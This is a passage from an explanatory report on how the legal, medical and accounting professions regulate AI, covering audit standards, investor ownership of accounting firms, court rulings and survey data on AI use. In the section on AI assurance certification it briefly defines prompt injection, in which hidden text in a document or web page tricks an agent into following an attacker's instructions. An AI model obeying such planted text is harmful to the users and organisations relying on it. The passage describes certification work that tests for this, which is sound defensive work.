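Device regulation depends partly on whether a doctor is involved. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that advises a doctor, if the doctor can examine the basis for the advice. Software that acts on a patient directly does not qualify. A doctor's approval can therefore satisfy the licensing law and keep the software outside the FDA's rules, while removing the doctor risks breaking the licensing law and bringing the software under those rules. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which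 states regulate, and would not tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised the same issue about Nolla with ASCO AI in Oncology, and also asked whether federal law limits prescribing to licensed humans.

The FDA is not acting on this for now. A spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging innovation. Companies are relying on this restraint, which a later administration could end without a new law.

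The FDA can also authorise autonomous AI. In 2018 it did so for a system, now called LumineticsCore, that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage and gives a result without a specialist reading the images. That system has one narrow use and its maker had to run a trial before selling it, whereas Doctronic's software covers about 190 drugs and nobody had to test it on refills first.

Insurers decide whether a lawful AI medical service is commercially viable. The AMA has no power over licences, but it owns the American code set for billing doctors' services, so it helps determine which AI services can send insurers a standard bill. Its code for the autonomous eye test took effect in 2021. Utah's officials still list payment as an unsettled question, and both Doctronic and Nolla charge patients directly. Medicare's drug plans pay for a drug only when the claim identifies an individual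 prescriber, which is probably one reason a Doctronic renewal can still carry a doctor's name.

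## How have accounting bodies responded to AI?

No accounting body has had a fight like the one over Doctronic, because most of the accounting work AI can take over was never reserved for accountants. Companies have sold spreadsheets and tax software directly to the public for decades. The profession's rules on AI mostly concern audits, its main reserved task.

Even some work that sounds like auditing is open to anyone. In September 2026 Cherry Hill Advisory began offering external quality assessments by a team made up mainly of AI agents (Gaetano, 2026, *Cherry Hill Advisory debuts AI agent-led EQAs*). These assessments are outside reviews of a company's internal audit department. A private association, the Institute of Internal Auditors, writes the standards for them and wants someone on the team to hold its certificate, but the state does not regulate them. A clinic that announced a team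 of diagnosticians made up mainly of AI agents would risk a charge of unauthorized practice.

### Rules for AI inside an audit

The AICPA writes the standards for audits of private companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress set up after Enron, writes them for listed companies. Neither has a separate auditing standard for AI. Their existing standards require auditors to collect enough reliable evidence, and more of it where a serious misstatement is more likely, but rarely specify who or what has to collect it.

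In October 2025 the AICPA published answers to technical questions, confirming that its standards allow automated tools, though the answers are not authoritative (RSM, *AICPA issues TQAs on use of technology*, 2025). A year later it issued a fuller practice aid (Bacudo, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, 2026). The first part covers clients that use AI in their accounts, and the second covers auditors' own use of AI. The partner in charge must understand the tools, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure that staff use them correctly. "The auditor remains responsible for the audit and the audit opinion," said Jennifer Burns, the AICPA's chief auditor.

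The division of work below follows from the auditor's duties to supervise, weigh evidence and reach the conclusion. The standards do not list forbidden uses of AI.

| Stage | What AI may do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Read contracts and minutes, suggest risks | Decide which risks matter and how large an error would be |
| Testing | Match payments to invoices, scan the whole ledger, send requests to banks | Judge whether the evidence is reliable and settle what the tool flags |
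| Estimates | Rebuild the client's forecasts and compare them with past results | Decide whether management's assumptions are reasonable |
| Opinion | Draft the report, look for gaps in the file | Review the work, conclude and sign |

Svetlana Gadzhieva, an accountant writing for CalCPA, the California society of CPAs, explains that the audit file must contain enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand what the AI did and why the team relied on it. A note that the team used an AI tool is not enough, and neither is a dashboard showing all green.

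Firms can do some of their checking of AI tools once for all their audits. Since December 2025, the AICPA's quality-management standards have required every firm that performs audits to run a quality-control system that covers technology. If a firm spends 40 hours testing a tool, that comes to 24 minutes per audit over 100 audits, but 10 hours per audit over four. Small firms will probably depend on whatever testing the software seller can show them.

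### Confirming a cash balance

The Journal of Accountancy's *How AI is transforming the audit* describes a set of AI agents that Citrin Cooperman, a New York accounting firm, expected to have soon. The agents would help auditors check that the money a client reports in its bank account at year-end exists. They would take the balance from the client's ledger, fill in a workpaper (the auditor's record of a test), and send a confirmation form to the bank. When the bank answered, they would compare its figure with the workpaper and call in a person if the two differed.

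If the bank reports $4,310,000, an agent could trace the $100,000 difference from the company's books to a cheque the company wrote on 30 December and the bank paid on 4 January. A junior auditor looks at the January statement and accepts the explanation, a manager reviews the file, and the partner considers the result with the other audit evidence before signing. The partner need not redo the comparison, but has to be satisfied that the team tested cash properly. At a listed company, a second partner who took no part in the audit must also review the main judgments before the firm issues its opinion.

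PCAOB's *AS 2310* requires the auditor to keep control of the exchange with the bank, which DiDio, Peña and colleagues summarise as choosing the items to confirm, sending the requests and receiving the replies. An AI agent run by the audit firm is presumably one of the auditor's tools, but an agent run by the client could not do this work, because the client would then control the evidence about itself.

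In 2003, auditors of the Italian food group Parmalat relied on a forged letter, on Bank of America letterhead, confirming an account of nearly €4 billion that did not exist. An AI agent that compared the letter with the ledger would have reported a match. Comparing the figures is much easier than establishing that the reply came from the bank.

Auditors can verify cash without a confirmation letter. The PCAOB's standard, which applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025, requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties but also accepts evidence that they get directly from the outside source. Some banks offer read-only access to their records for this purpose, according to Thomson Reuters. Software can use that access in seconds, and the access would be much harder to fake than a letter, so a rule that protects investors also makes automation easier. The same treatment will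 come later for private companies. The AICPA's new standard on cash takes effect for periods ending on or after 15 December 2028, though firms may adopt it early, according to Deloitte's *AICPA Releases Standard on External Confirmations* (2026).

Suppose a client has 20 accounts that each take an hour to check by hand. If AI agents match 19 of them, leaving a three-minute look at each, and the last takes an hour to sort out, the total drops from 20 hours to about 2. But if routine tests like this make up half of a 1,000-hour audit and all of them shrink by nine-tenths, the audit still takes 550 hours, so each auditor can handle only about 1.8 times as many audits. Firms are already cutting back human work in routine tests of payroll and revenue contracts as they rely more on AI agents, according to Controllers Council's summary of an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report.

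### The PCAOB and the cost of testing everything

Auditors traditionally test a sample. Software can examine every entry in the ledger, but the PCAOB's rules can make this more expensive. The board amended two standards to deal with what it calls technology-assisted analysis, and Gadzhieva reports that the changes are fully effective for audits of calendar year 2026. Auditors must assess whether electronic information is reliable and investigate the items their analysis flags to see whether they indicate errors or weak controls.

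If a company has 100,000 entries, an auditor who checks a sample of 60 at 20 minutes each spends 20 hours. A tool that reads every entry and flags 1 percent produces 1,000 items to investigate, which takes 100 hours at 6 minutes each. If the tool flags only 0.1 percent, the work takes 10 hours. The time saved depends on how many false alarms the tool raises, and a firm that tunes it to raise fewer has to be able to explain the tuning. PCAOB inspectors have faulted firms that used AI to spot unusual entries without recording how they calibrated the tool or dealt with false alarms, which is a deficiency even if the tool was right.

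The amendments do not specifically address AI. Audit firms mostly believe that the older standards permit it, but the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this, so an inspector could later disagree. In *Building Tomorrow's Audit*, a 2025 speech, Christina Ho, then a PCAOB board member, gave a hypothetical example of the likely result. A firm tests all its client's entries with AI, inspectors demand every detail of the model, and the firm returns to sampling because it is safer to defend. The example is convincing about the incentive, but it treats full coverage as better in itself, although a tool that reads every entry and misses the fraudulent ones is no improvement on a good sample.

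Ho had chaired a working group of ten outside specialists that the PCAOB launched in November 2022, on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The group finished its report in May 2024, but the board did not publish it until September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Task Force Calls on Audit Regulator to Champion AI Adoption* (2025) reported that the group wanted the regulator to advocate for AI. The group recommended a common format for audit records, so that software could learn from many audits, along with guidance on managing AI's risks and a laboratory where firms and regulators could experiment together. It also wanted auditors to learn more about technology, including that it cannot replace human judgment.

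The Trump administration installed new leaders at the PCAOB early in 2026. They dropped nearly all the pending rule-writing projects and kept only the research on technology from the 2025 agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). In March the board asked the public what its priorities should be, and dozens of respondents put AI and private equity at the top, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). One respondent, whose letter appears in Going Concern's *Firms (and Some Guy Obsessed With China) Have Weighed in*, warned that rules written too quickly could be too narrow to last, while delay would leave auditors without guidance.

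A second request for comment followed in June. By November the agenda in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* included staff guidance on clients' and auditors' use of "super intelligence", which seems to be the board's new name for AI in general. The agenda gives no date for the guidance. The chair, Jim Logothetis, told Vien of CFO Brew that "the firms are ahead of us" and that the board had only begun to think about training its inspectors in AI. PwC, one of the four largest firms, has been demonstrating its tools to them.

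The PCAOB has not blocked AI, but it has not made clear which uses it will accept, so firms bear the risk of getting it wrong. That favors the largest firms, which have the staff to document a tool and defend it to an inspector.

Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, offered help sooner. In June 2025 it published guidance that created no new requirements but worked through an example of auditors using AI to identify risky ledger entries, the same task in which American inspectors were finding faults. In September it opened an innovation hub, which Ho described as a model. But when the council reviewed how the six largest British firms approve automated tools, it found that they did little to measure whether the tools improved audits. Without that measurement, a regulator that encourages firms to use AI cannot tell whether investors have benefited.

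### How investors buy into accounting firms

Investors get around the rule that CPAs must own a majority of an audit firm by using an alternative practice structure, which splits the firm in two. Suppose a firm earns $30 million from audits and $70 million from tax work and consulting. After the split, a licensed firm owned by CPAs keeps the audits. A separate company takes the tax and consulting work, and investors may own most of it because those services aren't reserved for CPA firms. This company also employs the staff, owns the software and leases both to the audit firm. If the audit firm pays $28 million for them, most of the audit revenue goes to a company whose profits investors share, although they own none of the firm that signs the audit reports.

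Law firms have a similar structure in the management companies described earlier, but those companies can sell only support to lawyers. An accounting firm's business side can sell most of the firm's services to anyone, so accounting offers investors much more to buy.

The deals have grown quickly. The private-equity firm TowerBrook invested in EisnerAmper in 2021. New Mountain Capital bought into Citrin Cooperman the same year and into Grant Thornton's American firm in 2024. Blackstone took control of Citrin Cooperman's business from New Mountain in 2025. More recently, KKR made a deal with Crowe.

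Outside investment matters for AI because preparing a firm to use it is expensive and slow. Citrin Cooperman spent more than a year standardising its workpapers so that software could use them. A partner who will retire in three years has little reason to give up income for a system that pays off in six, while an investor can hope to recover the cost by selling the stake at a higher price. Investors also use their money to pay out older partners and buy smaller firms. According to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025), George Botic, the PCAOB's acting chair in 2025, worried that private equity's interest in short-term returns could damage audit quality and that heavy reliance on AI could weaken auditors' scepticism.

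The hardest dispute is about independence, the requirement that an auditor have no financial interest in a client. A fund might control the business side of an accounting firm and also own 40 other companies, including a chain of clinics that the firm audits. If the rules treat the fund as part of the audit firm, the firm has to give up the clinics and perhaps many other clients. If they do not, auditors whose pay depends on the fund will be auditing a company the fund owns. The AICPA's rule, from around 2000, holds people who directly supervise the audit partners to the full standard and applies looser limits to those further up the chain. Those limits may be too loose when one investor controls the whole chain.

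The AICPA has been reconsidering its independence rules. *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (Cohn, 2026) reports Ho's view that the AICPA should hear more from technology companies as audit standards change. NASBA has written a white paper on the structure in which CPAs own the audit firm on paper, and the state boards have to work out whether those CPAs also run it in practice. The PCAOB's staff plan to propose changes to its independence standards in the first quarter of 2027. They are considering whether some of the old standards duplicate the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules and whether changes in the industry call for new ones, so the proposal could loosen or tighten the rules.

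### Dropping the fifth year

While investors were buying into accounting firms, states were making it easier to become a CPA. The usual route required 150 credit hours, which meant a fifth year of study, plus a year of experience and the exam. The new route requires a bachelor's degree, two years of experience and the same exam. Ohio adopted it first, in January 2025, and the AICPA and NASBA then added it to their model statute. More than twenty states had passed similar laws by the end of the year, and others followed in 2026. Many of these laws also make it easier for CPAs to work outside their own state, because otherwise those who qualified by the new route might be unable to serve clients in other states.

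Both routes take about six years, but the new one saves a candidate $80,000 if the fifth year of study costs $20,000 in tuition and $60,000 in lost pay.

Supporters gave a shortage of accountants, not AI, as the reason for the change. The number of accounting graduates fell by 6.6 percent in the 2023–24 academic year, according to the AICPA trends report that Ho cites. The change fits the evidence described earlier that the extra year did little for quality.

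The AICPA's retreat on the extra year of education is harder to fit with the theory that professions restrict entry to protect their members. The AICPA defended the requirement for a long time and gave way only once firms were struggling to hire. The explanation may be that large accounting firms employ thousands of junior staff, so their owners gain when more people qualify, even if the typical CPA's scarcity value falls. A lawyer who practices alone doesn't have this reason to want more lawyers.

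States have replaced a year of classroom study with a second year of work experience at an awkward time, because firms are handing AI the routine tests that new staff used to learn on. Whether juniors learn as much in that second year as their predecessors did will depend on the work firms give them.

### Certifying AI systems

Accounting bodies have also treated AI as a market for assurance services. On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a certification for AI systems and agents, which they called the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of such systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). AIUC is a start-up that raised $15 million in 2025 to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025).

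The scheme combines two existing products, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). SOC 2 is a report in which a CPA firm examines a technology company's controls over areas such as security and privacy. No law requires the report, but large customers often refuse to buy without one. AIUC-1 is the start-up's standard, with more than 50 controls for AI agents. Some address prompt injection, in which hidden text in a document or web page tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser thinks a certificate's value will depend on the standard's structure and governance and on whether buyers accept it.

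The profession argues that CPAs are already equipped for the work because they have long practice in giving independent opinions, follow rules on objectivity, and can be punished through a licensing system if they break those rules. Carrie Kostelec, who works on AI assurance at the AICPA, told the Journal of Accountancy that this credibility and their skills leave CPAs "really well positioned". The AICPA and its Canadian counterpart made the same case in a joint paper, announced in CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025). Ho was more openly competitive, telling the profession that it would lead if it adapted quickly and could lose the opportunity if it did not. O'Bannon's *AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the AICPA put Pawlicki in charge of coordinating its AI work.

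The argument about independence is good, but the argument about skill is weaker. Checking ledgers does not teach accountants to test whether an AI agent will obey a malicious email. Firms can hire people who know how, but then the licence is evidence of the firm's honesty and procedures more than of its technical judgment. There is also a possible conflict of interest, because the company that wants the certificate normally pays for the review, as with audits. AIUC plans to sell insurance as well as set the standard, which gives it mixed incentives, because an insurer loses money when a bad system passes but sells more policies when more systems pass.

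This is an attempt to extend the profession's territory, but so far it has not reserved any new work for accountants. Only a CPA firm may issue the SOC 2 part, but any company may sell an AI system without the certificate, and other organisations certify companies under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, so buyers can go elsewhere if CPAs charge too much. That would change if a law or a powerful regulator required a CPA's report on AI systems, as happened with audits of company accounts. Many American companies bought these audits voluntarily before the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 made them compulsory for listed companies. Those laws gave accountants the one reserved task that still defines the profession.

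## Who can overrule a professional body, and why do the three differ?

Professional bodies in law, medicine and accounting have only the power that the state gives them. Legislators gave accountants their monopoly on audits, for example, and could take it away. Politicians, antitrust enforcers and judges protecting free speech have all taken back some of the professions' power. Lawyers have the most protection, because their regulator is usually a state's highest court.

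### When a board loses its immunity

The North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners had six dentists, one hygienist and one consumer, according to Faegre Drinker (2015). When non-dentists began selling teeth whitening, the board sent at least 47 letters telling them and others in the trade to stop, JD Supra reported. The FTC accused the board of illegally shutting out competitors.

Federal antitrust law does not stop a state from restricting competition as a matter of policy. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the board claimed to share the state's immunity, and the Supreme Court rejected the claim by six votes to three. The Court held that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is immune only when it is carrying out a clearly stated state policy and the state actively supervises it. Nobody outside the board had supervised its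 decision to treat teeth whitening as dentistry.

FTC staff later explained how they would apply the ruling. Mintz (2015) notes that practitioners can control a board without holding most of the seats, so a board with three dentists among seven members would need supervision if the dentists could veto its decisions. The supervisor must have the power to overturn the board's decisions and must not be a practitioner in the same market. According to JD Supra's *FTC Provides Guidance on State Regulatory Board Antitrust Liability*, the staff look for a written decision on the merits, not just a check that the board followed its own procedure.

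A medical board made up mostly of doctors could run into the same trouble if it told a chatbot company, without approval from an outside official, that the company's symptom checker was practising medicine. The company could sue, and the board would have to defend the restriction on its merits. The board might still win, because losing immunity does not mean it broke the law. It would be safer acting against software that prescribes drugs, because the legislature has plainly reserved that task. The danger comes from vague definitions of practice. North Carolina's dental statute did not mention whitening, and legislators wrote most medical statutes before people could ask software about their symptoms.

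Texas shows how this pressure can work. Its medical board required doctors to see a patient in person before prescribing by phone or video, and the telemedicine company Teladoc sued under antitrust law. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case, Mondaq reported. In 2017 the legislature removed the requirement, and Teladoc then dropped its suit.

The Regulatory Review's *Navigating the Terrain of Antitrust Oversight and State Regulation* (2015) reports that critics of the dental ruling worried about federal intrusion on state sovereignty. But the state supervision required can be limited. In one state, according to The National Law Review, the public health commissioner has 15 days after receiving a complaint to decide whether to review a health board's decision. A commissioner who lets every decision stand, however, would probably not satisfy the FTC.

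### Should practitioners decide?

Rebecca Allensworth, the law professor who wrote *The Licensing Racket*, thinks the problem goes deeper than competition law. Allensworth told Marketplace that board members know their profession well but are not experts in regulation and do not see how it slows the response to technology. In Tennessee, Allensworth watched the licensing board for alarm installers consider a programmer's facial recognition AI, which was meant to help schools and hospitals keep out known sex offenders. The board decided that this was close enough to installing an alarm to require a licence. Getting one would have taken months, and the programmer said competitors caught up in that time.

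Boards reply that only experts can judge safety. Utah's medical board argued it was best placed to decide whether an AI refill met the standard of care, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The board had a point, since the state's AI office proposed tighter rules on heart drugs and blood thinners after doctors and pharmacists criticised the pilot. But doctors can know that a drug needs a blood test without knowing how many patients will stop taking it if they have to see a doctor first. The alarm board had a much weaker case, because it was judging software that its members did not make or install.

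Practitioners can advise without being in charge. When Congress created the PCAOB, it required that exactly two of the five members be or have been certified public accountants. It also made the PCAOB's rules subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This addresses most of Allensworth's complaint, but the PCAOB has been slow on AI, which suggests that practitioner control is not the only cause of delay.

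### When advice counts as speech

If the First Amendment protects legal advice as speech, a state needs a good reason to reserve it for licence-holders, and how strong that reason must be depends on the kind of law. If a law targets what people say, courts apply strict scrutiny, and the state must prove that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, which it usually fails to do. If the law restricts speech for reasons unrelated to the message, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, and the state often wins. Some courts have required even less justification where a law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally.

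In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Kaley Chiles, a Colorado counsellor who treats clients only by talking. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but allowed them to support a minor who was exploring either. The majority held that the law favoured one viewpoint, and that professionals have much the same right to speak as everyone else.

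The ruling left licensing intact. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications, and that a state's interest in qualifications does not automatically let it dictate opinions. Justice Kagan added that a law that restricts speech on a subject without taking sides would raise a harder question. A ban on unlicensed legal advice is arguably such a law.

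Upsolve, a non-profit that wants volunteers to help people answer debt suits, is testing the question. In *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit accepted that the volunteers would only be speaking, since they would not draft pleadings or appear in court. But it classed New York's ban as content-neutral and sent the case back for intermediate scrutiny. The court reasoned that the ban depends on the "purpose, focus, and circumstance" of the advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026). So a pastor who may tell a congregation that many debt suits are defective still may not tell one member which box to tick.

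Upsolve has lost every court decision since then. The trial court dismissed its case on 6 March 2026 (*Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), and on 30 March the Supreme Court declined to review the Second Circuit's ruling. Upsolve appealed the dismissal, and its supporters were filing briefs in June. Shapiro's *Amicus Brief* describes the main question as whether New York must produce evidence that the advice harms anyone. If it must, it will struggle to do so, because bar enforcers have reported few cases of harm.

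The drone-mapping case from North Carolina went further in the state's favour. Michael Jones may sell aerial photographs of a customer's land, but adding a scale bar counts as surveying. His lawyers, Guidry, Gedge and Knight (2026), say in *Petition for Rehearing* that he would need nine years of supervised work to qualify as a surveyor. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit held that the law regulates professional conduct and affects speech only incidentally. It considered whether the speech has economic, legal, safety or health consequences, whether it takes place in a traditionally public space, and whether the state is trying to silence dissent. The court then applied a test looser than ordinary intermediate scrutiny and ruled for the state.

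The Supreme Court declined to hear Jones's case on 20 April 2026. His lawyers asked it to reconsider in light of *Chiles*, and the request was still pending in mid-June, according to MG+M's *Drones, Maps, and the First Amendment* (2026). Such requests rarely succeed, but his lawyers have a fair argument that the Fourth Circuit's factors do not match the *Chiles* test. Most of what a chatbot tells users about their own affairs is said in private and has legal, economic or health consequences, so under the Fourth Circuit's approach a state could restrict nearly all of it.

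Another case could divide the courts further. Elizabeth Brokamp, a therapist who wants to treat clients by video in places where she has no licence, lost in New York but won in a federal trial court in Washington, D.C. The D.C. case is now on appeal, according to Reason's *Does the First Amendment protect the right to practice therapy* (2026).

To win on free speech grounds, an AI company would first have to show that a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to accept that it is. If courts did accept it, the legal profession would have the most to lose, because so much of its reserved work is advice. A free speech claim would do little for Doctronic, because a prescription is an order that a pharmacy acts on, but it might help a symptom checker. Accountants' control of audits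 is safer still. An analyst may already write that a company's accounts look sound, but securities law requires an opinion from an independent accountant.

Illinois's ban on AI therapy also looks vulnerable. In *Chiles* the justices found that the first state bill to license counsellors dated from 1976, too recent to show a long tradition of regulating what counsellors say.

### Legislatures, sandboxes and Washington

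A legislature can rewrite a medical or accounting statute without the profession's consent. It can also create new roles that humans must fill. Rinehart counts seven states that have recently passed laws requiring human involvement in insurers' coverage decisions. Rhode Island requires grocery stores to keep one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts.

A regulatory sandbox takes the decision away from the legislature and often from the board too. In Utah the AI office and the licensing division could approve Doctronic without the medical board. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without licences they would otherwise need. The state's technology department runs the scheme, but any agency whose rules are affected must also approve, so the Texas Medical Board would probably have the veto that Utah's board lacked. Perrone lists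 Texas and Wyoming among the states waiving rules for AI. Hooper Lundy & Bookman expect disputes like Utah's in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, where it is unsettled who oversees clinical AI.

Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws more broadly. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, so its effect depends on judges and Congress.

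Neither measure targeted professional licensing. The House's ban exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable systems, so a law against practising medicine without a licence would probably have survived, but Illinois's ban on AI therapy probably would not have. Even the bill in Congress to let AI prescribe drugs would apply only in states that had authorised it.

Congress could do more in areas governed by federal law. In *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), the Supreme Court held that Florida could not stop a non-lawyer from preparing patent applications, because federal rules allowed him to. By the same logic, Congress could let AI services handle patent, immigration or Social Security claims anywhere in the country, even if state bars objected. Evictions, divorces and most debt suits would remain under state law.

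### Why the bar is harder to bypass

State supreme courts generally claim that state constitutions give them the power to regulate legal practice, and some have struck down statutes that interfered with it. In 1981 Washington's court struck down a law that let escrow agents fill in property documents, though it later created a limited licence for the work. When Arizona's court ruled in 1961 that estate agents could not prepare sales contracts, the agents had to go to the voters, who amended the state constitution the next year. Medical boards have no power to strike down a law.

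Courts also have stronger antitrust protection than boards. In *Hoover v. Ronwin* (1984), the Supreme Court treated a state supreme court regulating lawyers as the state itself, so a state court in that role needs no supervisor to be immune. A bar association acting on its own does not have this protection. LegalZoom sued the North Carolina State Bar under antitrust law a few months after the dental ruling, and they settled that year.

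The legal profession's protection from being overruled varies by state, and the Texas legislature's exemption for legal software has lasted. But in most states, a governor's AI office probably could not waive a court rule. Arizona and Utah opened their legal markets because their supreme courts chose to. Nearly all the judges who make that choice are lawyers, and they also have to handle the bad filings if the experiment fails.

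### Comparing the three

| | Law | Medicine | Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved territory | Broad: advice on a person's own case, representation in court | Broadest: diagnosis, treatment, prescribing | Narrow: audits and similar reports |
| Who has the final say | State supreme court | State legislature, or officials it lets waive rules; federal agencies for drugs and devices | SEC for audits of listed companies; state legislatures for licences |
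| Supervised AI use | Allowed; the lawyer checks the work | Allowed; the doctor answers for the result | Allowed; the auditor documents the tool and signs |
| Autonomous AI service | Banned almost everywhere; small exceptions in Utah's legal sandbox | Banned by default; pilots in Utah | Open for most work; not possible for audits |
| Outside owners | Banned in most states; allowed in Arizona | Restricted in many states, with wide exceptions | Minority stake in the audit firm; control of the rest |
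| Main response to AI | Ethics guidance, penalties for invented citations, defence of the ban on unlicensed advice | Doctors' responsibility for AI tools, resistance to automated prescribing | Guidance on using AI in audits, new services certifying AI |

The scope of the licence explains accounting best. Software companies could legally sell into most of the field, so the profession had little to defend. England also fits this explanation, since it reserves few legal tasks and its regulator approved an AI law firm in 2025. But scope can't explain why Utah lets software renew prescriptions while New York could prosecute a pastor for explaining a form, since both tasks are firmly reserved for licensed professionals.

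The risk of physical harm does not explain why the three professions differ. The wrong heart drug can kill, while the wrong box on a debt form usually costs money, so if risk set the order, medicine would have been the last to allow autonomous services, and it was not. Risk better explains details such as which drugs Utah kept off Doctronic's list.

Shortages fit the pattern better. Doctors are scarce, and accountants gave up the fifth year of study when firms could not hire enough people. The United States has well over a million lawyers, but lawyers whom ordinary people can afford are scarce. Yet Utah's medical board opposed the pilot even though about a fifth of the state's adults have no regular doctor. A shortage seems to change the rules only when somebody outside the profession, or a large employer within it, has the power to act on it.

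Who has the final say probably explains more of the gap between law and medicine than the size of each profession's lobby. Doctors have the advantage in political organisation, as the American Medical Association is one of the biggest lobbying spenders in Washington. Utah's doctors still lost because the decision belonged to officials who did not need their consent. Lawyers need to lobby less when judges make the rules.

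Utah comes close to a controlled comparison because it has the same voters and a sandbox for each profession. The court's legal sandbox has shrunk, while the executive branch's medical pilots have multiplied. But the court opened its sandbox five years before Doctronic signed its agreement, so judges are not always slower to reform. Three professions are too few to rule out the other explanations.

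In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that professions compete for control over kinds of problems, and that a change in one profession's territory disturbs its neighbours. Professions make their claims in the workplace, before the public and in law. A profession can win full control of a task, split it with a rival, or let the rival do the work under its supervision. It competes mainly through abstract knowledge, which lets its members redefine problems and claim new ones, and it struggles to keep control of work that becomes too routine.

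All three professions have behaved much as Abbott would expect. The doctors' association wants to place AI under the treating physician, as medicine did with nurses and technicians. Lawyers divided work with banks and insurers in the 1930s and have less experience sharing it with subordinates. Accountants are losing routine tests to software and are claiming the certification of AI as new work.

Abbott's account is weaker as a forecast, because it can explain almost any outcome after the fact. It does suggest that doctors will eventually give up routine refills but defend diagnosis. Nurse practitioners lobbied for decades to win the right to practise without a doctor's oversight in roughly half the states. Doctronic won a conditional version of that right from two state offices, for twelve months at a time.

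## How much do lawyers, doctors and accountants use AI?

Lawyers, doctors and accountants usually use AI for help with one piece of work, such as summarising a document. Some delegate a series of steps to it and check the result. In a few cases AI replaces the professional for a task, as when Doctronic's software renews a prescription from start to finish. By 2026 most lawyers and doctors used AI, but few delegated to it, and replacement was rare outside bookkeeping and tax returns. Programmers, who need no licence, showed a similar pattern in 2025, so licensing may not explain it.

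### Lawyers

In the American Bar Association's survey of 512 lawyers in private practice, the share using AI rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2024, according to LawNext's *ABA Tech Survey Finds Growing Adoption of AI in Legal Practice* (2025). Newer surveys give figures at least twice as high. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) is based on a survey of more than 700 lawyers. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), a survey of 506 lawyers, 70 percent of those at law firms used AI at least once a week. The share using it three or more times a week had risen from 27 to 47 percent in a year.

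Lawyers who answer surveys about AI are probably keener on it than those who don't, and some survey sponsors sell legal AI. LexisNexis, which sells it, found in *Scaling up* that 94 percent of 543 British legal professionals were using generative AI in mid-2026. The State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) is a better guide, because the bar doesn't sell AI and has surveyed its members twice. It found that 30 percent used AI in 2024 and 62 percent in 2026. *A significant percentage of US law school grads rarely uses AI* (So, 2026) reports that many recent graduates with access to AI rarely use it.

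Lawyers mainly use AI for research, emails, and drafting and summarising documents, which a consultant quoted by Law360 called "surface level" tasks. Firms are adopting AI more slowly than the people in them. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports this gap in a survey by 8am, a legal software company, in which nearly seven in ten legal professionals used generative AI. Law360's *Law Firms Embrace AI, But Full Deployment Remains Rare* found that most firms were running pilots in 2025.

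The best figures on delegation come from the *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (Thomson Reuters, 2026). Thomson Reuters surveyed 1,514 people in 27 countries in October and November 2025, 39 percent of them in the United States. Among law firms, 41 percent used generative AI at an organisational level and 16 percent used agents. Another 35 percent had no plans to use agents, according to *AI in the legal profession* (Black, 2026). Thomson Reuters sells legal AI, drew the sample from its own lists and screened out people unfamiliar with AI, so the 16 percent figure may be too high for late 2025. It is probably too low for today, because agents have improved a great deal since.

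### Doctors

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* reports that 81 percent of doctors use AI or are aware of it in their practice. That figure includes 9 percent who weren't sure which tools their practice offered. Seventy-two percent named at least one use, up from 48 percent in 2024 and 38 percent in 2023. The association surveyed 1,692 American doctors in January and February 2026, and 1,342 of them answered this question.

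The most common use of AI was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39 percent, three times the share in 2024. Thirty percent of doctors used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28 percent used it for billing codes and visit notes. Only 17 percent used it to help with a diagnosis, up from 12 percent. Doctors who use AI this way still make the diagnosis themselves, so this isn't delegation. The survey has no question directly comparable to the one about agents in law firms.

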